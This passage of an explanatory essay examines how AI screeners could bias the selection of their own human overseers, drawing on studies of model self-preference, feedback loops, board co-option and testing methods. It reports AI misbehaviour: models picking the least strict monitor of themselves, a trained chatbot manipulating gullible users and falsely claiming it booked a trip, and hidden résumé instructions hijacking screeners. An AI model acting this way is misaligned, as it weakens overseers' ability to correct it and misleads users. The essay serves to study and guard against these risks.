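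The models were less consistent when they judged each other's work. DeepSeek-V3 tended to prefer its own summaries, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) looked for the same favouritism in an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and machine-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Some texts appeal to every model, and some models prefer machine-written text more strongly than others do. After he allowed for both, models favoured their own writing by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more.

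If each model favoured only its own prose, an organisation worried about an AI choosing its own overseers could remove the bias by screening with a different model. Switching models will not help much if they favour machine-written prose in general.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured model, scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates. When the evaluators could also read the CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters was 0.12 points.

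The model used to write the letters could affect which candidates got through. In the worst combination, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones for this reason, though ordinary variation in the scores displaced about 2 of the 25 anyway. Measurable features of the text, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement, explained nearly all of the evaluators' preferences between writers.

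### Why style and deference are different things

A preference for a certain kind of prose is different from a preference for deferential people, since applicants who check everything an AI tells them and applicants who check nothing can both ask a chatbot to polish their cover letters. Xu and colleagues and Pagan and colleagues varied who wrote the text, but not what applicants thought of AI. Mao and colleagues varied what applicants thought of AI and had GPT-4o rewrite all four versions, so the sceptic lost to rivals whose introductions came from the same writer.

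The remedies differ as well. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, which reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries from 82 points to 61. Adding the votes of two small models with little such preference reduced it to 30. An employer could go further by asking for plain facts on a form, which would leave little style to judge. But a form that asked about experience with AI would still reveal which candidates were sceptical of AI.

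Style could work as a proxy for attitude if sceptics are less willing to let AI write their applications. Suppose that 80 per cent of enthusiasts and 40 per cent of sceptics use a tool whose writing the screener favours, and that using it makes an applicant 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, the top of the range that Xu and colleagues found. Enthusiasts would then be about 19 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than sceptics, even though the screener had no information about anyone's opinions. The gap would disappear if everyone used the tool.

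### Newer models and other jobs

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the résumé test by Mao and colleagues, and all four developers have since released newer models, to which the older results may not carry over. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on thousands of paired résumés with names associated with different racial groups. It found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations.

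The seven models in the résumé test do not show a clear trend from older to newer models. When the sceptic competed against an otherwise identical candidate who didn't mention AI, Claude 4.5 Sonnet penalised the sceptic far more heavily than Claude 3 Haiku did. When the candidates were different people, the trusting candidate's advantage over the sceptic was much smaller with Claude 4.5 Sonnet than with Claude 3 Haiku, and smaller with Gemini 3 Flash than with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Perhaps the newer models distinguish qualifications better, so fewer pairs are close enough for attitude to decide. But two pairs of models are too few to establish this, and the two Claude models also differ in size.

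The job may affect a screener's choices more than the model does. None of the applicants was competing to oversee an AI, and a screener might value caution more highly if the post called for it. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) offers some support for this. In its experiments, AI agents chose among partners who differed only in personality. They picked imaginative partners for generating ideas, conscientious ones for structured work, and anxious, vigilant ones for finding errors. They showed no preference for personalities like their own.

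A screener that reasoned the same way might prefer the sceptic for an overseer's post. However, the agents were relying on stereotypes. They treated anxiety as a sign of skill in quality control even though the researchers had told them all the candidates were equally capable. A screener with this habit could pass over Osei, who catches errors calmly, and choose Brandt because he sounds more vigilant.

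A model might also choose differently if it were the one being supervised. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that models required to pick a monitor for their own misbehaviour mostly picked the one that seemed least strict.

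## When the chosen overseers grade the AI that chose them

An AI that preferred deferential overseers could choose them at every vacancy, but repetition alone would not make each group more deferential than the last. Suppose a utility appoints a new review panel every year from the same population of applicants, using the same scoring rule. If the first panel is slightly more deferential than the applicants, the tenth will, on average, be more deferential than the applicants by the same amount.

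The bias can grow only if the people already chosen affect who applies next or how the software chooses among them.

### How one panel shapes the next

Overseers may have to approve changes to the screening rule. If the software's supplier proposed giving more weight to "a constructive attitude to automation", a panel of people like Hale, who approves everything, would agree to it. Osei would probably ask what the phrase measures.

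Developers may also use the overseers' ratings to retrain the AI. They commonly train language models to produce more of what people rate highly, so ratings from a panel that approves nearly everything would do little to correct the AI's bad habits. If the same model also screens the candidates for overseer, those habits could include flaws in its screening.

The pool of applicants may change too, if more sceptics stay away after each round because people like them never get appointed.

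Feedback does not always favour deference, though. A deferential panel would approve a proposal to make the screener fairer as readily as one to make it favour deference more, so it magnifies whatever changes are proposed. The bias may also shrink if so many applicants learn to praise AI that praise no longer signals deference.

### Five rounds of feedback

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast a small bias could grow. Suppose the correlation between candidates' scores and their deference starts at 0.1, and the screener accepts the top 10 per cent. As in the earlier single-round example, multiplying the correlation by 1.755 gives the rise in average deference, here about 0.18 standard deviations. Now suppose that each panel's influence adds a tenth of this shift to the correlation in the next round:

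next correlation = correlation + 0.1 × (1.755 × correlation) = 1.1755 × correlation

| Panel | Correlation between score and deference | Average deference above the pool (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Fourth | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Fifth | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Sixth | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Five rounds of feedback raise the correlation from 0.1 to about 0.22. If we again count the least deferential 16 per cent of the pool as sceptics, the chance that a panel of twelve has no sceptics rises from about 22 per cent for the first panel to 38 per cent for the sixth.

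Nobody has measured how strong such feedback would be in a real organisation, and the figure of a tenth is only a guess. The formula also can't hold for long, because in the fifteenth round it would push the correlation above its maximum of 1. But it does show that growth depends on how selective the screener is and whether anyone corrects the scoring rule. If the screener accepted the top half of applicants instead of the top tenth, the correlation would reach only about 0.15 after five rounds. If someone checked the scoring rule after each round and removed 15 per cent of the correlation, it would not grow.

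### Rewarding an AI for having easy judges

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model that make identical recommendations, and each version screens the people who will rate it. Through some quirk of training, one version tends to choose people who copy the AI's decisions, and the other tends to choose people who judge each case independently. If the developer kept the version with the higher approval rate, it would be the one whose raters copy its decisions. The developer would then have rewarded that version for choosing raters who are easy to satisfy, even though neither version planned this.

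Whether this happens depends on how long a period the reward covers. If training scores each recommendation separately, the choice of an overseer gets no credit for the approvals that follow. It does get credit if the developer adds up approvals over a whole year, or compares versions after they have been running for a while.

A developer could introduce that longer view by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a news site whose software is scored on how well it predicts which articles readers will click. The software can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call such an incentive "hidden" if the software learns as though it did not exist, and they built small tests to find out what makes software respond to it.

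In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its current score, so it should have defected, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, giving up points in the current round for a higher score in the next. The reward hadn't changed, but learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds scored well when the training process selected which ones to copy.

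Q-learning, a common method, failed the same test in three of five runs without any copying. It usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This made cooperating look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news site. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and the site's readership changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Some of this drift was built into the simulation, so only the extra speed is evidence of the training method's effect, and it appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent.

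Their remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made earlier. This mostly worked in the small tests, but not on the simulated news site. The equivalent for overseers would be to have each version of the AI graded by a panel that another version chose. That would help less if all versions favoured the same kind of person, and all seven models that Mao and colleagues tested disfavoured the same sceptic.

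### Changing the judges' minds

An AI might also make its existing judges easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who does not want to see them, so the system loses 100 points the first time. But this turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points every time after that. If the system's goal is to please Bob as he is at each moment, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

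The paper deals with one person, Bob, whose preferences change. The arithmetic would be much the same if the system could replace Bob with someone who already liked conspiracy theories, except that the system would avoid the initial loss.

Scoring the system by Bob's original preferences, whatever he comes to think later, would remove its incentive to convert him. But if Bob was a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would score highest by keeping him one. Similarly, an organisation that always judged its AI by the first panel's standards would preserve those standards, whether strict or lax. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system and found a fault in each. Some rewarded influence that people would not want, and others were so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing.

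### Finding the people who are easy to please

A model can benefit from lenient judges even if it has no power to choose them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them to give in.

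Even when this minority made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

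The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In a different task, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. A chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim falsely that it had booked the trip, while one trained with the filter learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will see its answer. An overseer on a permanent panel is more like a user, because the AI might deal with the same few people for months. If it had screened them, it might also have their files.

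None of these studies let an AI choose its own raters. Williams and colleagues fixed the share of susceptible users in advance, so the model could only treat them differently from other users. The learners on the simulated news site could change who visited, but the visitors only provided clicks for the learners to predict and did not rate the learners.

Parts of this process have since come to look more realistic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In 2026 Mao and colleagues depicted the wider process as a "self-reinforcing loop" running from biased screeners to boards that trust AI too much. But they simulated only one pass, in which the boards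 neither rated the screener nor changed its rules.

### Directors who joined under the chief executive

Company boards provide the best evidence of how people judge someone who helped choose them. Directors can dismiss a chief executive and set their pay, but chief executives usually have some say in who joins the board, and shareholders nearly always elect the candidates they are offered.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, from 1996 to 2010. It measured "co-option", the share of each board's directors who had joined after the current chief executive took office. Co-option averaged 47 per cent. By the usual definition, 69 per cent of directors were independent, meaning they were neither employees of the company nor otherwise affiliated with it.

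Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after the company's shares have done badly. When co-option was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average, this link was almost two-thirds weaker. When every director had joined under the chief executive, it nearly disappeared. Companies often describe a dismissal as voluntary, so the researchers counted anyone who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, which must have included some people who chose to go. With other factors held constant, these departures became more common as co-option rose, but they depended less on performance.

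The same increase in co-option was associated with 7 per cent higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. These chief executives' wealth was no more closely tied to the share price than other chief executives', so the higher pay does not seem to be compensation for taking more risk.

Whether directors were independent by the usual definition explained little about how strictly they monitored the chief executive. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive took office seemed to be weak monitors, while those already on the board seemed to be stricter. This is slightly surprising, because the earlier directors had generally chosen the chief executive and might have wanted to defend their choice.

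### Does co-option cause weak oversight?

Good performance could also explain these patterns. A chief executive who does well stays longer, sees more directors join and earns more, and the board may have good reason to forgive one bad year. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and allowed for the chief executive's tenure, but some other change within a company could still have affected both co-option and pay.

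They therefore used new stock exchange rules, which from 2002 required boards to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added independent directors, who all joined under the sitting chief executive, so co-option rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's success. The effect on pay was still clear. The evidence for an effect on dismissals was weaker, since a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten if there were no real effect. The effects on company investment and on the link between pay and performance were indistinguishable from zero.

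Other reforms took effect at about the same time. The researchers estimated their influence from companies that already met the new rules and subtracted it. This works only if the reforms affected both groups of companies in the same way.

Even if co-option does cause milder oversight, that may not always be bad. *The bright side of co-opted boards* argues that such boards encourage innovation, because managers who are less afraid of dismissal can take on projects that might fail. An AI might likewise recommend maintenance that costs a lot now and pays off in ten years, and a panel that judged the plan on this year's budget would reject a good plan. However, *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that companies whose boards were more co-opted performed worse on environmental and diversity programmes, especially where the chief executive was powerful.

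### Ninety years of boards

*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) examined whether chief executives weaken their boards over time, using records of American companies from 1918 to 2011 that cover more than 16,000 chief executives. The share of independent directors fell by only about 0.14 percentage points for each year of a chief executive's tenure. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with one who was not. After 2002, the share did not fall with tenure. A board's independence at the start predicted its independence decades later far better than anything a chief executive did.

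This seriously challenges the idea that a selector's influence inevitably builds up. But it concerns independence, which Coles and colleagues had found to be a poor guide. In their data, the share of independent directors stayed near 69 per cent however long the chief executive had served, while co-option kept rising because new independent directors replaced the old ones. So a board can look equally independent every year while a growing share of its members have joined under the person they supervise.

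Graham and colleagues also found signs that some chief executives had become too secure. They counted chief executives as powerful if they were founders, had served for a long time or also chaired the board. When a powerful chief executive died in office, the company's shares did about 3 per cent better than when a less powerful one died. Investors would probably not have reacted this way if power had come only from ability.

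The 2002 rules made boards more independent. But afterwards, long-serving chief executives became more likely to also be made chair of the board. Chairing its meetings may have made up for some of the influence they had lost over who joined it.

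## Testing a screening AI and limiting its influence

Counting independent directors revealed little about how strictly a board monitored its chief executive. An employer can learn more about its overseers by testing the screening AI and the candidates on cases where the employer already knows the answer. It can also let the AI decide less. These measures take time or money, and a pliable candidate could get through any one of them.

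### Two files that differ in one respect

To run a matched-pair test, the employer takes ordinary applications for an overseer's post and writes two versions of each. In the first, a former manager recalls that when the candidate disagreed with the planning software, she followed its recommendation and noted her concern. In the second, she held the recommendation back until someone had checked it. Everything else stays the same, including the length and tone. The employer then counts how many of each version the screening AI passes. For this post, the second version should pass at least as often as the first, so if the first passes more often, the AI may be favouring pliable candidates.

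A third version, in which the candidate holds back a human supervisor's instruction, helps to interpret the result. If the AI marks this candidate down too, it probably penalizes disagreement in general.

People should write the files, because a language model might give one version a style that the screener favours. Specialists should then check that the versions differ only as intended, which is difficult. For *Can AI Judge You?*, 15 specialists reviewed résumés that the researchers had deliberately made stronger or weaker, and their average agreement with the intended order was 81 per cent.

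A small gap takes many files to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, the number of files needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of accusing a fair screener to 5 per cent (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of finding a real gap (its power). For pass rates of 50 and 45 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 files per group.

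Stricter screening makes the test harder. The other two rows of this table use the pass rates estimated earlier from GPT-4o's bias against sceptics.

| Pass rates to tell apart | Files needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |
| 10% and 8.3% | about 4,500 |
| 1% and 0.76% | about 24,000 |

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, which wastes information if every file appears in both versions. Suppose that in 7 of every 100 pairs only the compliant version passes, and in 2 of every 100 only the challenging version does. The gap is again 5 points, but about 280 pairs are enough to detect it, because the employer can ignore the pairs in which both versions pass or both fail. The 566 résumés that Mao and colleagues used would have been more than enough.

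Numerical scores can also reveal differences that pass-or-fail verdicts hide. In one test in *Can AI Judge You?*, a model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time.

Software reads thousands of test files cheaply, so most of the cost lies in writing and checking them. The employer would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. The test covers only the trait its designers varied, so a screener could treat both versions of a file alike and still favour deferential people based on some other sign, such as a record free of disputes. A model that recognised the files as a test might also behave differently, which is a reason to mix them in with real applications.

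### Recommendations known to be wrong

A planted-error test examines the candidates instead of the software. Each candidate reviews a set of AI recommendations, some of which the employer knows to be wrong, and the employer measures the share of those errors the candidate catches.

Telling a very good overseer from a poor one takes few planted errors. For catch rates of 90 and 50 per cent, the same formula gives about 17 per candidate. If the pass mark is 13 out of 17, a candidate who catches half of all errors will pass by luck about one time in 40, and one who catches 90 per cent will fail about one time in 45. A candidate who catches 80 per cent would pass this test about three times in four, and reliably telling 80 from 90 per cent would take nearly 200 planted errors.

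Brandt, who rejects everything, would score 17 out of 17. The employer therefore has to mix in correct recommendations. With 50 of them, a candidate with a false-override rate of 10 per cent will wrongly reject about five, while one with a rate of half a per cent will most likely reject none. Reviewing all 67 recommendations at five minutes each takes about five and a half hours.

Such a test is easier than the real job because a quarter of its recommendations are wrong, and people who keep finding errors will keep looking. If only one in 20 were wrong, as in the earlier example of an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the candidate would need 340 recommendations and about 28 hours. Few employers would pay for a test that long, and few candidates would agree to take it.

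The tests of AI overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* suggest two refinements. The researchers recorded whether an overseer that rejected a bad recommendation also named the requirement it broke. An employer could likewise count an objection to the transformer plan only if the candidate pointed to the serial number. The researchers also found that poor labelling caused many false alarms. The recommendations concerned restaurants, and when customer reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, confusion about which restaurant was meant accounted for about 60 per cent of the overseers' reasons for rejecting good recommendations. Candidates who reject sound work may therefore only be confused by a badly prepared test.

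The AI under oversight should not write the errors. It would produce mistakes that it can already detect, so a candidate who shared its blind spots would do well. Better material comes from the system's real failures, especially those discovered by other means, and from engineers who work for neither the supplier nor the manager who wants the post filled. The AI also should not see the questions beforehand or mark the answers.

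*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgment in science, describes a suitable procedure, in which the examiner first establishes the right answer independently, then keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. The protocol also compares how an AI performs with neutral instructions and when explicitly asked to look for errors. Making the same comparison with candidates could help to separate those who fail for different reasons. Pryce, who can't read an oil test, would miss the error either way, while a capable but careless candidate would find it when asked to look.

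A test with planted errors would be less likely to expose Hale, who sees errors and approves them anyway. He knows an examiner is watching, so he will probably object during the test and go back to approving everything once he has the job. To catch him, the employer has to keep planting errors without warning after he is appointed, and block any he approves before anyone acts on them.

Later tests would also detect honest changes in behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their earlier behaviour. The paper recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding the system does not hurt their careers.

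All this takes far more effort than a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether overseers have been trained and told about over-reliance on AI, and whether there is a stop button. Hale and Pryce could both satisfy an auditor on every item. But Langer and colleagues warn that empirical tests need people with the skills to run them, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test where a checklist gives no clear answer.

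### Trying out people the screener rejected

If only the chosen candidates take the planted-error test, the employer still learns nothing about the people it turned away. It could pay some of them to take the same test in a simulated control room with no access to real systems or secrets. This would provide some of the missing data without the risk of hiring someone the screener considered unsafe.

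To test the screening AI, the employer should try out a random sample of all the people the AI rejected. Trying only those who narrowly missed the cut-off would show whether the cut-off was in the right place, but not whether the AI had ranked some of the best people at the bottom.

If catch rates on the test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the employer needs to test about 63 accepted and 63 rejected candidates to detect a 10-point difference between the groups' averages. If each test takes a day, the employer would pay for 126 days of work, which a large agency or a group of utilities could afford more easily than a single hospital. If the rejected group did as well as the accepted one, the AI's scores would not help the employer predict performance on this part of the job.

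The exercise can't show who would leak a document or take a bribe, because participants are given no secrets and offered no bribes. Some people invited will also refuse, and those most insulted by a rejection may be among the frankest.

### Facts without a ranking

An employer can also narrow the AI's role, most simply by letting it collect facts but not score or rank anyone. The AI would confirm degrees and licences, list previous jobs and note gaps between them, and people would judge the candidates. This would prevent a model biased against sceptics from giving them low scores.

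Having people read every application takes up the time that the software was supposed to save. At ten minutes each, 500 applications take about 83 hours. As a compromise, the AI could remove applicants who lack a required qualification that anyone can verify, such as an engineering licence, and people could read the remaining files.

The AI could still influence the result by leaving things out, as it did when the engineer's file contained her manager's complaint but not her colleague's explanation. Auditors can check for this by comparing summaries with the original records. If they find no serious omissions in 60 randomly chosen files, the true rate is probably below 5 per cent, because at that rate a sample of 60 would have none only about one time in 20. This check takes less work than most, but it depends on the original records being complete. If nobody interviewed the colleague, comparing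 the summary with the record won't reveal that the explanation is missing.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Publishing the criteria lets outsiders ask what a phrase like "a constructive attitude to automation" measures, but applicants can also use the criteria to decide what to write. That matters less if the criterion is a skill that the employer will test, because a candidate who learns to find errors in maintenance plans after seeing that skill in the advertisement is a better candidate for it.

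The employer must also control who can change the criteria or make exceptions. *Can AI Judge You?* tested screening models with requests from staff who had no authority to make them, such as waiving a requirement or excluding a qualified applicant. Without clear rules on permissions, about 65 per cent of these requests succeeded. Instructions hidden in applicants' résumés succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. Identifying each user's permissions and separating instructions from résumé text reduced the first figure to as little as 1 per cent and the second to below 6 per cent. These measures would stop a junior official from making an unauthorised exception for a friend. A minister with the authority to set the rules could still ask for loyal candidates, though a log of changes would at least leave evidence.

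Telling rejected applicants why they failed, and letting them appeal to a person who has not seen the AI's score, should correct plain mistakes of fact. For example, the engineer could point out that the safety test really was false. But models' stated reasons often do not match their decisions, so an applicant may argue against a reason that did not affect the decision. A single appeal also cannot reveal a small bias, which becomes visible only in the pass rates of many applicants. Rewriting the AI's instructions cannot replace these measures, since the changes that Mao and colleagues tried did not remove the bias.

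### A second screener from another developer

An employer could have two AI systems read every application and keep any applicant that either one passes. Suppose each system wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good candidates. Both will reject only 4 per cent of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they make the same mistakes, the employer still loses 20 per cent despite paying for a second system.

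The two systems could well share mistakes even if different developers built them, since the seven models that disfavoured the sceptic came from four developers. The employer should therefore run the matched-pair test on both systems before relying on one to correct the other.

An employer may not know whether it has bought two different models, because companies that sell recruitment software often build it on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement with a bank's software and compliance teams in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They found that the seller may lack technical information about the model inside its own product, which leaves the employer with even less.

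People added as a further check might each leave responsibility to the others. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk with two official overseers when they applied their oversight framework to hiring.

### Who makes the final choice

A committee that chooses from the AI's shortlist, using the AI's summaries, depends on the AI even if every member is independent of the supplier. More advice may not solve this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports on two studies of ways to help people judge the output of an AI they know is mostly, but not always, correct. It concludes that useful help is difficult to give. It is safer for members to read the original applications and record their own opinions before they see any score. No member should have a bonus that depends on the AI's success.

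An employer can test the AI's shortlist during hiring by giving the committee ten unmarked files, five from the shortlist and five drawn at random from applicants the AI rejected who meet the formal requirements. If the committee chooses rejected applicants for about half of the vacancies over several years, the AI's ranking is not helping the committee find the people it wants. The test doubles the committee's reading, and it won't reveal the AI's preference for agreeable candidates if the committee shares it.

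Choosing by lot among all candidates who pass the planted-error test would remove the AI's influence over which of them gets the post, but it would also discard any useful information in the AI's scores. If separate bodies, such as a regulator, a trade union and the utility, each appointed some members of a panel, a single screener's preferences would not shape the whole panel.

### Are people any better at choosing?

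Human selectors have favourites too, so a biased AI might still be an improvement. To find out, the employer has to count the good overseers that the AI and the human selectors each reject and the poor ones they each accept.

Suppose that of 100 candidates who take the planted-error test, 40 do well and 60 do badly. Managers and an AI then judge the same applications without seeing the test results.

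| Selector | Good candidates rejected (of 40) | Poor candidates accepted (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 16 (40%) | 18 (30%) |
| Screening AI | 10 (25%) | 12 (20%) |

With these invented numbers, the AI is better on both counts, and an employer that went back to screening by managers because the AI was biased would end up with worse overseers. The employer should still check who is being rejected. If 9 of the AI's 10 mistaken rejections were sceptics, compared with 8 of the managers' 16, the AI would wrongly reject slightly more of the people most likely to disagree with it, despite its better overall record.

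Measuring the managers' bias is harder than measuring the software's. A person who sees two nearly identical files will guess what the test is about, so each manager should see only one version of each file. This rules out the paired design, which needs fewer files. To detect a difference between pass rates of 50 and 45 per cent, the employer needs the full 1,560 files per group, and at ten minutes each, the 3,120 readings take 520 hours. Employers may therefore know much more about their software's bias than about their managers', and could wrongly conclude that the software is more biased.

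### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk", so most of the Act's duties apply to it. According to Punzi and colleagues, the company that supplies such a system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, keep records, give employers enough information to interpret the output, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. A supplier that builds on another company's model is still responsible for compliance. The Act also gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to a meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system.

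The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of guidance on the Act, gives examples of which systems count as high-risk. AI that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk is classed as high-risk, even if a person formally reviews the result, because the label heavily influences who advances. Software that looks up a professional licence and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt from the high-risk duties, as is software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. These examples come close to distinguishing between ranking people and gathering facts. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, adds that under the Commission's draft guidelines an employer can't escape the classification merely by putting a human in the loop.

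Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for recruitment, and it does not forbid an AI to help choose its own overseers.

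These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The regulation also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and employers now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

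The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that uses AI to screen overseers for secret work may therefore not have to meet these rules, although a hospital that screens its overseers with AI will.

### Who decides on an American clearance

Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, makes access to classified information a discretionary decision based on judgments by "appropriately trained adjudicative personnel". Rejected applicants can get a written explanation, as far as national security allows, and can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The panel matters because the courts offer little help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears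 federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a refusal.

The order long predates language models and does not limit what software may do before the adjudicator opens the file. An official who reads an AI's summary, agrees with it and signs the decision has made the judgment the order requires. When eVetting adjudicates simple cases, it meets the same requirement only if an official reviews them.
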